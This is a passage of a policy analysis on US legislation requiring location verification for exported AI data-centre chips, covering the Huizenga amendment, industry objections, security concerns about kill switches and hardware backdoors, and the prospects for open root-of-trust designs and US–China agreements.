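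*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), filed in June for the annual defence bill, would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a way of verifying whether exported AI data-centre chips had illegally gone to a forbidden destination. The department could accept inspections, a reliable company's statement that it still has all its chips, or timed location checks. The amendment doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch, or any location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. It exempts foundries unless they also design the chips.

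So the first stage would need neither a new circuit block nor help from design software suppliers. After two years the department would report on stronger mechanisms, such as better protection against tampering, and it could require them up to two years after that. Blocks like Caliptra might matter at that stage. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticises this timetable and adds that inspections need to be unannounced, because an owner who knows the date can move the evidence.

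By 4 December 2026 the bill was close to passing but not yet law. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to attach it and two other export control bills to the defence bill. Congress had not yet released the final text, so its terms may differ from Huizenga's. Foster wants to go further. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he told MIT Technology Review that he would propose that advanced GPUs need an operating licence before they can connect. His proposal resembles RAND's offline licensing.

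### The objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include NVIDIA, opposes the bill. SIA (2026) called the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could build them. NVIDIA has not confirmed this, but on 30 November it announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs to use Fleet Intelligence. It gave no starting date. The objection is therefore now much weaker for location checks, though it still applies to mechanisms that limit use.

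The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that compulsory location checks would give attackers new ways into systems that use the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that a timed check needs only a software update and gives nobody hidden access. This reply is convincing for chips that already answer attestation requests. A remote licence is more dangerous, because an attacker who disrupted the licensing system could stop a whole data centre.

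Foreign buyers may fear a backdoor whatever the bill says. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over claims that its H20 chip could be tracked and shut down remotely, according to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches. An open design addresses part of this fear because a buyer's engineers can read the code, but they still can't easily confirm that the manufactured chip matches it. Openness also doesn't help if the buyer objects to the function itself, since a documented kill switch can still shut down the chip.

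Transformer describes the commercial risk that buyers who distrust American chips will turn to Huawei, although Huawei was still far behind in quality and volume in 2025. That risk depends largely on what else the buyer can get. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a sales manager at a server company with a base in Malaysia, where AI chips now need a licence, said the company would gladly adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval. One reseller is weak evidence, but the same reasoning probably applies to many buyers who would otherwise get no chips.

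The most serious objection to using design suppliers is that governments may not need them. A few companies design most AI accelerators, and governments can legally require NVIDIA and AMD to build certain functions into their chips. Those two companies also know their own circuits far better than Synopsys does. A standard block would be more useful to the many smaller companies now designing accelerators, each of which might otherwise build a root of trust with its own flaws.

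Neither a US law nor a licence term would apply to a Huawei accelerator made by SMIC. China would have to agree to include the mechanism, presumably in return for the same in American chips. An open block would suit such an agreement because engineers in both countries could inspect it and adapt its published code to SMIC's process as well as TSMC's. The two governments would still have to decide who controls the keys and the rules, and find every factory that could make accelerators without the block.
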